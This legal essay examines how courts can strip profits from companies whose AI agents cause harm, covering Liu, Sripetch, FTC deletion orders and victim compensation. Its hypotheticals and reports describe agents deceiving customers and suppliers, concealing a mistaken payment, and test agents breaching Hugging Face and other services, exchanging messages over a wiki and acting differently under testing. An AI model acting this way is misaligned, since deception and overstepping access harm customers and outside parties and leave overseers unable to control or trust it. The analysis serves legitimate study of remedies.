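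The 40,000 customers who switched each paid an extra $30, so the company's receipts were $1.2m. The company subtracts the $200,000 it spent providing the more expensive plan. Normally it can deduct only marginal costs, meaning costs it would not have had without these sales. It can't deduct a share of the chief executive's salary, for example, because it would have paid that anyway.

The fourth step is to separate the profit caused by the wrong from profit with other causes. Suppose the agent sent the false message to 200,000 customers and 20% of them switched, while 10% of 50,000 similar customers switched after the company made them an honest offer of the same plan. About 20,000 of the 40,000 who switched after the false message would probably have accepted an honest offer too, so only about half of the profit came from the lie.

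Finally, the company owes interest because it has had the use of the money. The table assumes simple interest of 5% a year for two years.

| | Everyone switched because of the lie | Half would have switched anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Receipts from the 40,000 customers | $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Cost of serving them | −$200,000 | −$200,000 |
| Profit the company would have made honestly | $0 | −$500,000 |
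| Net profit from the false message | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Interest | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Total | $1,100,000 | $550,000 |

The second column is reliable only if the comparison behind it is fair. If the honest offers went mainly to customers who kept running out of data, those customers were more interested in a bigger plan than other customers were, and the company is claiming too many honest sales.

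The $500,000 also doesn't cap what customers can claim for themselves. Under American contract law, a customer who wants to undo the deal generally has to show that the false statement contributed substantially to her decision, but she doesn't have to prove that she would otherwise have refused. So some of the 20,000 could still get their $30 back.

### Which costs count

In US securities cases, courts have had to deduct legitimate costs from the gain to be returned since the Supreme Court decided *Liu v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2020). Charles Liu and his wife, Xin Wang, raised nearly $27m from foreign investors for a cancer-treatment centre. Liu spent nearly $20m on marketing and salaries, far more than he had told investors he would, and diverted much of the money to personal accounts and to a company Wang controlled. The trial court ordered the couple to give up everything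 they had raised except the $234,899 left in the project's accounts.

The Supreme Court sent the case back by eight votes to one. It held that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, can use its power to seek "equitable relief" to take no more than a wrongdoer's net profit, and must take it for the victims. The lower court therefore had to decide which of the couple's expenses were legitimate and should be deducted. Lease payments and treatment equipment arguably had value apart from the fraud. But a court can refuse to deduct inflated salaries if they are just a way of paying out the proceeds, particularly when the whole business was wrongful.

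The phone company's network costs easily pass this test, but a $100,000 bonus to the sales director for the agent's results probably does not. The developer's fee for the sales conversations is harder to classify, because the company did pay it but got only false messages in return. The Restatement's general rule lets a defendant deduct all marginal costs, because a defendant who can't deduct them ends up worse off than before the wrong. *Liu* gives a court more room to refuse the deduction. The fee was only $5,000 in this example, but a company whose agents hold millions of conversations would have good reason to argue for deducting it.

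*American Master Lease* shows how much a gross figure can exceed the net one. Investors paid $2.3m for shares in a new company that three managers of an existing business had set up in breach of their duties to that business. The investors later sold the shares for $5.8m, payable in two halves. They received the first $2.9m but accepted $400,000 in place of the second half, so their profit was about $1.0m. The jury awarded $5.8m, after the judge had told jurors to ignore anything that happened once the investors had acquired their gain. The appeal court ordered a new trial on the amount, in which the jury could also consider the business's argument that the $400,000 deal was a sham to make the profit look small.

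*Liu* also explains why disgorgement usually can't make one company give up another's profit. In *Elizabeth v. Pavement Co.* (1878), a city hired contractors who laid paving that infringed a patent. Only the contractors had made a profit, so only they had to pay. Similarly, a developer that only sold the phone company access to a model would owe at most its own profit. Partners in concerted wrongdoing are an exception, which might apply if the developer took a share of the money from the extra bills and knew how the agent was getting it. Compensation can work differently, since joint and several liability may leave one careless company paying the whole loss.

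### Profits when nobody lost money

The SEC can now take a trader's illegal profit without proving that any investor lost money. The U.S. Supreme Court settled this on 4 June in *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), ruling unanimously against Ongkaruck Sripetch. He had run frauds involving at least 20 penny-stock companies. In some of these frauds, he and others promoted shares and sold them once the price rose. The SEC asked for more than $4.1m. Sripetch argued that *Liu* allowed disgorgement only for victims, and that investors who had lost nothing were not victims.

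Justice Gorsuch's opinion rested on the difference between damages and remedies based on gain. Courts have long awarded gains to people who lost nothing. In a 1936 Kentucky case, a man ran tours of a cave, about a third of which lay under his neighbour's land. The neighbour had no way into the cave and lost nothing from the tours, but he received a third of the profits. In Virginia, a coal company had permission to carry coal from one tract across another man's property. It also carried coal from elsewhere across the property, and the property's owner won $500 despite admitting he had suffered almost no harm.

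Sripetch also argued that disgorgement is supposed to restore the status quo. Gorsuch answered that a court sometimes has to choose whose status quo to restore. It can return the wrongdoer to his earlier position by taking his gain, or let him keep it because the victim is no worse off. Courts have traditionally taken the gain.

The investors' rights must still have been violated, which Sripetch didn't dispute. The Court left open whether the SEC could take profits from a breach that violated no investor's rights. It also left open what happens to money that cannot reach victims, as it had in *Liu*. The SEC argues that a provision Congress added in 2021 frees it from the rule that disgorgement must be for victims. The Court assumed that the rule still applied, because the SEC won either way.

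Whether the Treasury can keep gains that are too expensive to return to victims could matter a great deal for trading agents. Suppose an agent makes $2m by using confidential information in five million small trades, or 40 cents a trade. Finding each counterparty would cost more than 40 cents. If the Treasury cannot keep the money either, the deployer will argue that nobody can take it.

Justice Thomas agreed with the result but argued that defendants should get a jury. The Seventh Amendment guarantees juries for traditional legal remedies, such as damages, but not for equitable ones, which judges historically awarded. In 2021, Congress had listed disgorgement separately from "equitable relief" and given it its own time limits. Thomas also thought the SEC was using disgorgement much like a fine. In 2024, the SEC obtained orders for $6.1bn and returned $345m to victims. The comparison overstates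 the gap somewhat, because the SEC collects less than courts order. It told the Court that it sets aside 88% of what it collects for distribution, but conceded that victims might not receive all of that.

*Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement* (Cadigan, Shah and Skey, 2026) puts the SEC's disgorgement orders for fiscal 2025 at $10.8bn including interest, though one long-running case accounts for much of that. Appeals courts disagree about whether defendants in disgorgement cases have a right to a jury, so the question may well return to the Supreme Court. Bloomberg Tax's *What the SEC Gave Up to Win Its Supreme Court Disgorgement Case* advises defendants to demand a jury whenever the SEC won't return the money to investors, and to make the SEC show who would be paid. If juries hear these cases, they would have to judge expert evidence about what an agent could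 have earned honestly.

### The FTC's remaining routes to refunds

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles most deceptive selling, has narrower powers. In *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously overturned a $1.27bn order against Scott Tucker, a payday lender. The FTC had obtained the order under section 13(b) of its governing statute, which mentions injunctions but not money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), section 13(b) had been the FTC's main way of getting money for first-time violations.

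The FTC now has to rely on other provisions:

- It can win a final order in its own administrative process and then sue for money for consumers under section 19. It must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. This is slow.
- It can go straight to court under section 19 if the company broke a specific FTC rule. Its 2025 rule on hidden fees would cover a hotel's booking agent that quotes a room without the compulsory resort fee.
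- Some statutes give it the same power. Amazon agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5bn in refunds and a $1bn penalty over Prime subscriptions, in a case under a law on online sign-ups.
- It can seek civil penalties from a company that knew the FTC had already ruled a practice unfair or deceptive. Those go to the Treasury.

Section 19 exists to redress injury to consumers, so it is poorly suited to recovering profits that exceed their losses. It might not help the phone company's customers, because the FTC Act exempts ordinary telephone service. They would be more likely to get refunds through a state attorney general.

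### English law

The English equivalent of disgorgement is the account of profits. English lawyers treat it as a remedy for particular wrongs, separate from unjust enrichment, so whether a court will order it depends heavily on the type of wrong. Courts readily order it for breach of confidence or disloyalty by someone in a position of trust, but for breach of contract only in exceptional cases. They may also refuse it in cases of fraud. In *Halifax Building Society v Thomas* (1996), a man lied to get a mortgage, and the flat was later sold for more than he owed. The lender had recovered its loan in full, and the Court of Appeal refused to give the lender the surplus.

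English law is stricter with fiduciaries, people who owe somebody undivided loyalty. If they are disloyal, they can't reduce the amount they must return by showing that they would have made the same profit honestly. The UK Supreme Court confirmed this rule in *Rukhadze v Recovery Partners* (2025). A marketplace that promised buyers a loyal agent and then steered them to favoured sellers might therefore be unable to use the argument that saved the phone company $500,000.

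### What the defendant knew

In American law, how much a recipient must return depends heavily on fault. Suppose a hotel accidentally sends its linen supplier $48,000 instead of $4,800, and the supplier's treasury agent puts the extra $43,200 into shares that are now worth $60,000. If the supplier had no reason to suspect a mistake, it owes $43,200 plus interest and keeps the $16,800 gain. If it knew the money was not its own, it is a conscious wrongdoer under the Restatement and owes the full $60,000. It would still owe $43,200 if the shares had fallen.

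Taking the whole profit removes the temptation to gamble with other people's money. Someone who honestly thinks the money is theirs faces no such temptation. *Wooden-Ware Co. v. United States* (1882) also distinguished between honest and deliberate takers. It concerned timber cut without permission on a Native American reservation, worth 25 cents a cord where it was felled and $3.50 in the town where the buyer took delivery. An innocent trespasser could deduct the labour that had added the extra value, while a deliberate one owed the full $3.50. The buyer had done nothing wrong, but it owed $3.50 a cord because the sellers had taken the timber deliberately.

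### When only the agent knew

The case is harder if no human at the supplier noticed the error. The agent spotted that the payment was ten times the invoice, wrote in its log that it would not mention this, and bought the shares. On a literal reading, the supplier is not a conscious wrongdoer and would owe only $43,200. But a court would normally treat a human bookkeeper's knowledge as the supplier's, so the literal reading would let the supplier keep $16,800 because it had replaced its bookkeeper with software.

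Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that nobody should get a lower duty of care by using an AI agent in place of a human one. They propose that courts presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They also propose that, where a legal rule depends on what a person knew or intended, courts instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained or used the program acted reasonably. Courts usually consider actual states of mind to protect human freedom. For example, a speaker who fears being punished for an honest mistake may say nothing. Ayres and Balkin point out that this concern doesn't apply to software.

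Their examples are defamation and copyright. The two proposals can give different answers for the linen supplier. Under the first, the agent counts as having intended the hotel's loss, because its silence would foreseeably cause that loss. If the supplier is responsible for its agent's intentions, it owes $60,000. Under the second, a supplier that had tested its agent properly and checked large payments acted reasonably, which suggests it owes $43,200. Ayres and Balkin take the second approach to copyright. They say a language model can't infringe "willfully", so a court should ask whether the people involved behaved reasonably.

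Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would give more weight to what the agent did. They see intent as a legal tool for allocating responsibility, not a description of a mental state. Courts already convict corporations, which have no minds, of crimes that require intent. They would treat an AI system's conduct as its human principal's and use a list of factors to decide when to call that conduct intentional for a particular legal purpose. They also criticise Ayres and Balkin for tracing responsibility back to humans on the ground that software lacks mental states. This is a little unfair, as Ayres and Balkin also want courts to ascribe intentions to programs.

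Attributing the agent's apparent knowledge to the deployer seems the better rule for disgorgement, whatever its merits in criminal law. Taking only the net profit from a careful deployer leaves it where it would have been if the agent had behaved properly, so an occasional mistake about state of mind does limited damage. Resolving doubts against the wrongdoer could cost a careful deployer some honest profit, but a court could drop that rule when no human was at fault.

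A more serious objection is that a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its behaviour. Relying on logs alone would also favour a deployer whose agent wrote nothing down. The pattern of conduct would help with both problems. If the supplier's agent chased every underpayment and never reported an overpayment, a court could infer a good deal about what drove its behaviour without reading its reasoning.

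### Deployers who ignored warnings

Often somebody at the deployer will have been warned, which makes the question easier. In *Kansas v. Nebraska*, the dispute over river water, Nebraska argued that it had not broken the agreement deliberately. The U.S. Supreme Court (2015) ordered disgorgement anyway. Nebraska had been told each year that it was exceeding its share, and it "knowingly exposed Kansas to a substantial risk". The Court also explained that compensation alone would not have deterred Nebraska enough, because Nebraska could have paid for Kansas's loss and still kept a profit.

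A deployer could receive similar warnings from its own tests, customer complaints or a developer's published findings about the model. If 60 customers wrote to the phone company in the first week to say that the cheap plan was still on its website, the company would have trouble claiming innocence for the following weeks. Its gains before the first complaints might still count as innocent.

The warning should be reasonably specific. If knowing that AI agents sometimes lie were enough, every deployer would be a conscious wrongdoer from the first day. Nebraska's warnings concerned its own water use, and the closest equivalent is evidence that this agent, or this model in the same kind of job, has been deceiving people. The deployer's response to the warning should also affect how much it must return. The Court ordered Nebraska to return only part of its gain, partly because the state had changed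 its practices, so a deployer that corrected its agent promptly could ask for similar treatment.

### Gains that are hard to price

Some agents save money instead of earning it. In the egg-washing case, the trial court valued the saved labour at $10 a week, but the machine's owner received less because he had asked for less. If an agent uses a stranger's idle servers, the saving would be valued at cloud companies' published rental prices. If an agent skips a compulsory identity check, the saving is what the check would have cost.

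Market share is harder to value because the benefit outlasts the wrong. Suppose a broadband company's agent tells a rival's customers that the rival is closing down, and 1,000 of them switch. The company makes $10 a month from each of them, and they stay for an average of 20 months. If the whole stay counts, the company gains $200,000. Under the Restatement, later gains count if they are identifiable, measurable and not too remote. But customers who stay after learning the truth probably have other reasons to stay, so a sensible cut-off is the date when the company corrects the lie. If that is six months after they joined, the gain is about $60,000. American courts treat insider trading similarly. Someone who buys shares on secret good news and holds them for years gives up only the gain made up to a reasonable time after the news becomes public.

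Data can have several defensible prices. If an agent copies 100,000 customer records, a licence for similar records might cost 10 cents each, or $10,000. Collecting them from scratch might cost $2 each, or $200,000. The licence fee is the better measure if the owner would have sold a licence; otherwise, the collection cost is better. If the data has gone into a model, nobody may be able to tell how much of the model's value came from it, which is one reason regulators sometimes order the model deleted instead.

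When a product mixes rightful and wrongful material, courts have sometimes awarded an estimated percentage of the profits. *Brief of Remedies and Restitution Scholars* (Laycock, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) describes *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures* (1940), in which MGM had copied a play for a film. The playwrights received 20% of the film's profits, the lower court's most generous estimate of the play's contribution. A court could use the same method for a trading agent that drew on one stolen document and dozens of public sources.

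### Rerunning the agent

Courts have rarely been able to replay a negotiation to see how it would have gone without the lie. With an AI agent, this is sometimes possible, at least roughly. In Andon Labs' vending tests, Claude Opus 5.5 lied about its current supplier's price and got a soda for $1.00 instead of $1.35. If a real deployer bought 10,000 sodas at $1.00 this way, its gain would be $3,500, assuming an honest agent would have paid $1.35. The gain would be smaller if an honest agent would also have negotiated a discount.

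To estimate what the lie was worth, an expert would load the same model version, instructions and earlier messages, and have another model play the supplier. The expert would then run the negotiation 200 times with the false claim blocked. Suppose the average price is $1.20, with a standard deviation of 15 cents. That average is accurate to within about 2 cents, 19 times out of 20 (twice 15 divided by the square root of 200). The lie was therefore worth about 20 cents a soda, or $2,000, give or take $200.

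The $200 margin covers only random variation between runs, but the real supplier may also have been more or less stubborn than the simulated one. Running the negotiation another 200 times with the lie left in would help check this. If the simulated supplier usually agrees to about $1.00, as the real one did, its answers to the honest version are more believable.

Reruns work best for a short exchange. Over a longer period, an early lie changes how much money the agent has and what it does next, and the outcomes of whole reruns may vary so much that a court can learn very little from them. A different, more honest model is a poor substitute, because it may also be a better or worse negotiator. For trading agents, a rerun on historical prices also ignores the effect that different orders would have had on those prices.

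The right model may also be unavailable, because most deployers rent access to a model and can't keep a copy, and developers withdraw old versions. A court would need to order the developer early in the case to preserve the version. Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may bargain differently when they do.

The deployer shouldn't run the test alone, because it owes less if the honest agent negotiates a lower price. Both sides should agree on the instructions, the simulated supplier and the number of runs before anyone sees a result. If they can't agree, or the model no longer exists, the court can start from the $1.35 that the agent was paying. The deployer would then owe $3,500 unless it could show by other means that an honest agent would have got a lower price.

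## Deleting data and models obtained by a wrong

A wrongful gain can keep earning money after a case ends. Suppose a software company's agent copies 100,000 customer records from a rival, and the company trains a sales model on them. A court can take the profit the model has made so far, but the company can keep profiting if it still has the model. Deleting only the records wouldn't prevent this, because training has already adjusted the model's weights and the model no longer needs the records to work.

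Model deletion is an order to destroy a model built with wrongfully obtained data, along with that data. Many American lawyers call it algorithmic disgorgement, and the FTC has used it since 2019. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter argued as an FTC commissioner that companies that collect data illegally "should not be able to profit from either the data or any algorithm" they build with it, according to the law firm Mintz (2024).

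### The FTC's deletion orders

The first order concerned Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that deceptively collected Facebook users' data to profile voters. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, the company had to delete the data and any algorithms or equations that came "in whole or in part" from it. Read literally, that wording requires deleting a model even if only one in a million of the records used to build it was improperly collected.

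Later orders kept this approach. The law firm Lathrop GPM describes those against Everalbum, WW, Ring and Edmodo.

| Company | Conduct | What it had to destroy | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Collected Facebook data by deception | The data and any algorithms derived from it | None |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Kept photos after users closed their accounts, and misled users about face recognition | Those photos, face data taken without consent, and models built from users' face data | None |
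| WW, formerly Weight Watchers, 2022 | Collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent | The data and models built from it | $1.5m penalty |
| Ring, 2023 | Let employees watch customers' private videos, and had weak security | Videos and face data from before 2018, and products derived from them | $5.8m for refunds |
| Edmodo, 2023 | Collected schoolchildren's data for advertising without parental consent | Models and algorithms built from the data | $6m penalty |
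| Rite Aid, settled December 2023 | Used face recognition unfairly in its shops | Customers' images and models built from them | None |
| Avast, 2024 | Sold its users' browsing histories | The browsing data and algorithms derived from it | $16.5m |

In January 2025 the FTC also finalised an order against Gravy Analytics, a broker of phone-location data. With some exceptions, Gravy had to delete its past location data and any products built from it.

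Nearly all these companies settled, so judges have had little chance to decide whether the FTC can impose deletion on a company that contests it. Wilf-Townsend argues in *The Deletion Remedy* (2025) that it can. The Supreme Court's AMG decision stopped the FTC from using its injunction power to collect money for past wrongs, but deletion collects no money and restricts what a company does in future. Copyright law has a clearer rule that lets courts order the destruction of articles used to make unlawful copies. Margot Kaminski, who reviewed Wilf-Townsend's article for Jotwell, suspects that FTC commissioners used deletion partly as a substitute for the monetary remedies they had lost.

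### Tainted data and harmful use

The FTC's earlier cases were about how companies collected or kept data, but its case against Rite Aid was mainly about how the pharmacy chain used face recognition. Rite Aid used it to look for suspected shoplifters, and its staff followed or accused customers whom the system had misidentified.

Christina Lee, a law professor at George Washington University, argues in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (*UC Irvine Law Review*) that the FTC has been using "two distinct remedies that happen to share the same mechanics". She distinguishes deletion because a company took the training data wrongly from deletion because a model's use does harm. The first resembles disgorgement, since it takes away what the company obtained by a wrong. The second is closer to a product recall, which can apply even if the manufacturer did nothing wrong.

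The distinction changes what each side has to prove. A company accused of training on stolen data can't defend itself by showing that its model behaves well. If the complaint is about harm, the company may have bought all its data legally, and it should be allowed to keep the model if it can make it safe. A recall can range from a warning label or a small repair to a halt in production with refunds. The EU's AI Act already lets authorities order the recall or withdrawal of an AI system.

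The sales model trained on a rival's records belongs in the stolen-data category. The phone company's agent, which told customers their cheap plan had ended, belongs in the harmful-use category even if the company owned all the training data.

### The case against deletion

Christina Lee objects that deletion may not match the harm. Destroying Rite Aid's models protected future shoppers but did nothing for people staff had already accused of theft. Conversely, a model trained on stolen photographs may do no further harm, and deleting it could cost its owner far more than the photographs were worth.

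Deletion can also have little effect on the wrongdoer. Cambridge Analytica had gone bankrupt the year before the FTC's order. Everalbum's successor, Paravision, said it had already released a newer face-recognition model that used none of the app's photos. The problem may be worse for AI agents because most deployers rent their models. A deployer that misuses a rented model has no model of its own to delete and can quickly rent another.

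If the order covers the developer's model instead, it affects everyone else who uses that model. A hospital's appointment system and a small firm's accounting agent could stop working because a third company fed stolen records into the model they share. Christina Lee accepts that such an order might be justified for an egregious offence or a very serious danger, but not in most cases.

She also thinks regulators should consider remedies that leave the company with a usable model. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Frazier and Lee (2026) discuss injunctions, filters on a model's output, further training and machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular data without rebuilding the model. Unlearning would often be cheaper than retraining from scratch, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) points out that removing specific training examples doesn't guarantee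 that a model will stop producing similar material, since it may have learned the same thing from other data. If the rival's prices also appeared in a trade magazine, a model might still state them after a perfect removal of the stolen file.

Wilf-Townsend mainly objects that deletion can be disproportionate. He calls the FTC's approach a "no bad bytes" rule, because a little unlawful data condemns the whole model. The rival's 100,000 records might come to 10 million tokens, which is one millionth of a 10-trillion-token training set. He would ask how much of the model's value comes from the unlawful data, and also consider the company's culpability, the hardship to each side and the alternatives. Kaminski replies that this brings back the valuation problem that deletion helped avoid.

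### The reply

Defenders of deletion worry that companies will treat penalties as a business expense. *Position* (2026), a paper on copyright infringement during AI training, argues that a company will take data whenever the expected penalty is smaller than the licence fee. If the remedy is only to delete the source files after the model has shipped, the company keeps the model it trained on them.

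If a licence for the rival's records would have cost $10,000 and one in four companies that copy them gets caught, charging each caught company $10,000 makes copying cost $2,500 on average. The penalty would have to be $40,000 just to make copying as expensive as buying a licence. The risk of losing a model that cost millions would deter copying much more strongly, and a court could order the model deleted without calculating the value of the records.

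This is a convincing argument against deleting only the files. It is less convincing for deleting a large general model, because a court can increase the damages instead. American trade secret law, for example, lets a court triple the ordinary damages for wilful and malicious copying. Deletion makes most sense for a model built mainly from the stolen data, such as the sales model, or one that keeps exposing private information and can't be repaired.

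### What to erase after an agent copies files

An agent can leave copies of stolen information in several places, and the right treatment differs for each.

- **Files.** The deployer should delete these, including backups and any copies it sent to others. Before it does, a court-appointed expert should take a sealed copy, or nobody will be able to check later what the agent took.
- **Memory.** Many agents save notes to read in later tasks. One might say that the rival's ten largest customers renew in March, and a search for the rival's files would never find it. Restoring the memory from a backup made before the copying is safer, though the deployer loses its legitimate notes since then unless the expert can pick them out.
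- **Logs.** These are the evidence, so the expert should keep them until the case ends. The deployer should delete its working copy, especially if it uses old logs as training data.
- **Models.** An agent that only reads a file doesn't change the model it runs on, because the weights stay the same. The model needs attention only if the deployer or developer later trained on the file, the memory or the logs.

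If the deployer trained its own version, it should delete that version and retrain from the original model without the tainted material. This might cost a few thousand dollars and would affect nobody else. If the developer used the deployer's logs to train a general model, a better order would require the developer to remove the logs from future training, test whether the model can reproduce the records, and block it from doing so.

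Deletion can't remove every advantage the company gained. Its staff may remember who the rival's best customers are, and some of those customers may already have switched. An injunction can deal with part of this by removing the company's head start. If the company would have needed six months to build the list honestly, a court could bar it from using the information to approach those customers for six months.

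### When an agent has learned to lie

The phone company's agent poses a different problem, since it may have learned to send its false message because the message worked. If the company used reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour, and rewarded bigger bills, the tendency to send the message would be partly stored in the model's weights. If the message came only from an instruction or a saved note, the company could delete that text and leave the model alone.

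Retraining the agent to tell the truth would protect future customers, as an injunction would, but it would not compensate the 40,000 who overpaid. A court could go further and treat the tuned model as part of the gain, since the company improved it by deceiving people. But if the tuning cost $20,000, deleting the model would take only $20,000 from a company that made $1.0m.

The company still needs to keep the agent from lying again. An agent trained not to say that the cheap plan has ended may instead say that the plan excludes rural areas, so the company should test the agent in sales situations that the retraining didn't cover. The company should also remove the conversations in which the lie succeeded from its training data, or the next version may learn the same tactic.

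### Paying the owner instead

Deletion destroys value without transferring any to the victim. If the software company deletes a sales model that cost $2m to build, it loses $2m and the rival gets none of it. If the company is a start-up and the model is its only asset, deletion may also leave it unable to pay the rival. Ring's customers got refunds because the settlement included money as well as deletion. Companies seem more willing to withdraw content or products than to compensate people. Xiao and colleagues found 97 incidents in which AI companies took down content or recalled a product, and 53 in which they compensated people.

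In *Unjust enrichment as a remedy for AI's unauthorised use of protected data*, Li and Jyh-An Lee (2026) argue that the developer should pay the data's owner. They would ask whether the developer gained from the data, whether the gain came at the owner's expense, whether it was unjust, and whether the developer has a defence. Gains include the licence fee the developer avoided and a better model. The owner doesn't have to prove a financial loss and can recover more than she lost. Developers benefit too, because they can pay without admitting that they broke the law and can keep using the model.

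The claim is much weaker in the United States. Courts there often hold that copyright law pre-empts it, so an owner who complains of copying can sue only under copyright law. Li and Lee describe a plaintiff, David Millette, who tried to avoid this by suing OpenAI for unjust enrichment alone. In *Lehrman v. Lovo* (2025), a judge dismissed voice actors' unjust enrichment claim because New York's publicity statute already covered the use of their voices. English law is more flexible. But in any country, if copyright law permits the training, it is hard to explain why the resulting gain is unjust. Li and Lee accept that fair use could defeat both the copyright claim and the unjust enrichment claim.

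Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan, in *Generative AI Training as Unjust Enrichment*, hope to avoid pre-emption by focusing on training, as distinct from collecting the works or producing output. They would have developers pay creators roughly the market value of their contribution, but would not let creators stop the training. That compromise is reasonable for millions of novels and photographs, but it suits a rival's confidential records less well, because the rival would probably never have sold them to a competitor and its customers haven't agreed to a sale.

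When an agent copies business files, the victim faces fewer of these legal obstacles, because American trade secret statutes already let courts award unjust enrichment and, in some cases, a reasonable royalty. A licence fee works best when similar data has a market price and the stolen data is a small part of the model's training data. A share of the profit works better when the data's contribution is large and measurable. If the sales model earns $400,000 a year and an otherwise identical model trained without the rival's records would earn $300,000, the rival has a good claim to $100,000 for each year of use.

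Anthropic's 2025 settlement with authors combined payment with limited deletion. The judge had ruled that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5bn, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files, but it kept its models.

A profit share can put victims in the awkward position of gaining when the business that wronged them grows. Clearview AI scraped billions of photographs to build a face-recognition system for the police. It couldn't afford a large payment, so a settlement that a judge approved in 2025 gave the people in its database a claim worth 23% of the company, about $52m at the time. More than twenty state attorneys general objected. The settlement didn't stop Clearview from using the photographs.

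## Finding the victims and dividing the money

After a company gives up its profit, the money still has to reach the victims. The phone company's customers will get their $1.0m only after someone has found them and worked out what each of them lost. An agent's records help, but a log often holds only an account number or a web address, and identifying the person behind it and proving their loss can take months.

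### From the logs to a list of names

Searching the logs for a single phrase would miss victims, because an agent words the same lie in many ways. Suppose 45,000 customers moved to the more expensive plan while the phone company's agent was running. Investigators have a language model look for conversations where the agent claimed that the cheap plan had ended, and it correctly flags 39,000. They then read a random 300 of the other 6,000 conversations and find the false message in 50. That suggests the search missed about 1,000 victims, so they should read all 6,000, which takes 300 hours at three minutes each. Refunding all 6,000 customers without reading their conversations would be quicker, but it would give about 5,000 people $30 they had not lost.

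The next job is to sort the victims, because the kind of loss affects where their details are and how to pay them.

| Who lost | Example | Where to find them | How to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct customers | The 40,000 who overpaid | Billing records | Credit on the next bill |
| Customers with a further loss | The 3,000 with bank fees | Their own bank statements | Short claims form |
| People the agent displaced | The gym member who lost a place on the waiting list | The gym's booking software | The place back, or money if it is too late |
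| Outsiders whose systems the agent entered | Hugging Face | The agent's logs | The cost of the clean-up |
| Buyers who paid an inflated price | Customers of vending machines that fixed prices | Card records, or nowhere | Refund to the card, or an indirect payment |

In the price-fixing example, each buyer overpaid by 34 cents. The operators could refund people who paid by card but not those who paid in coins, because nobody knows who they are. Processing a card refund might cost more than the refund itself.

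Victims then need to hear what happened, how much they will get and whether they have to do anything. A credit on the phone bill with a line of explanation works better than an email with a link, because the email looks like a scam and scammers will copy it.

### Hugging Face: finding the victims

The biggest search for an agent's victims so far is probably the one OpenAI began in July 2026. About 700 agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

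Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, stopped it, and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert at OpenAI went off on 19 July, staff traced the attack to their own agents on 20 July, and the company said so publicly on 21 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) dates the peak of the attack to 11–13 July, so OpenAI took about a week to learn that it was responsible.

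It then looked for other victims. On 28 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents had also entered four accounts on four other services, using login details left exposed online. They relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another and only read the other two. Reuters reported, in a story listed under the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604*, that the agents had compromised a customer of Modal Labs, a New York technology company.

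By early August OpenAI had scanned more than 7 billion logs, using 3 million hours of computing time on AI chips. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, put the cost at between $4m and $15m. AI systems pick out possible cases and people examine the evidence. By October the review covered about 50 petabytes of records and cost more than $500,000 a day, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Thirty days of searching at that rate costs at least $15m, which is probably far more than most of the affected organisations lost. That is a good reason to make the responsible company pay for the search separately, instead of deducting the cost from the victims' money.

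OpenAI is working backwards month by month from July. It first notifies organisations whose security its agents may have bypassed or whose services they disrupted, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). By 26 September it had notified more than 100. Some may have lost nothing, because OpenAI also sends a notice when it can't tell whether the information its agents read was meant to be public.

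Individuals were harder to reach. OpenAI found 53 cases in which agents had posted ChatGPT users' images to hosting sites, and it asked the sites to remove them. Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026) reported in *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* that the company would not tell Reuters whether the images showed real people.

Some victims found out late or had to investigate for themselves. An agent bypassed restrictions on Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June, and the authorities did not hear about it until September. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, found that OpenAI's agents had sent its servers millions of automated requests. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) reports that these requests may have contributed to an outage in May, when half of outside queries to the Wikidata database timed out. Wikimedia's staff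 had to work out who was responsible, and its donors paid for their time.

The way OpenAI classified incidents may have delayed some notices. It treated the Hugging Face case as a security incident and disclosed it promptly. But when its agents took over a wiki to exchange messages, it treated this as another example of the misbehaviour it was already studying, according to SiliconANGLE. The wiki's volunteers still had to clean up. Companies should decide whether to notify outsiders based on what happened to them, regardless of which department handles the case.

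The company responsible also controls the records and decides what they show. California alleges that OpenAI told state investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. Some of the others may not have harmed anyone outside the company. An independent administrator with access to the logs could check, and victims would have more reason to trust the findings. OpenAI gave two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, about 1,300 agent transcripts, but these focused on 7 to 13 July.

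### Hugging Face: who gets paid

Instead of suing, Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI in late July to publish the agents' traces, the step-by-step records of what they did. He also asked for $100m worth of computing power so that Hugging Face's users could build better defences against such attacks. OpenAI had agreed to neither request when The Next Web published *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*.

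Delangue was asking for transparency and infrastructure instead of damages, as TechSpot put it. The $100m was not an estimate of Hugging Face's loss, and much of the computing power would have gone to researchers the break-in had not affected. At October's rate, $100m would pay for less than 200 days of OpenAI's own log search.

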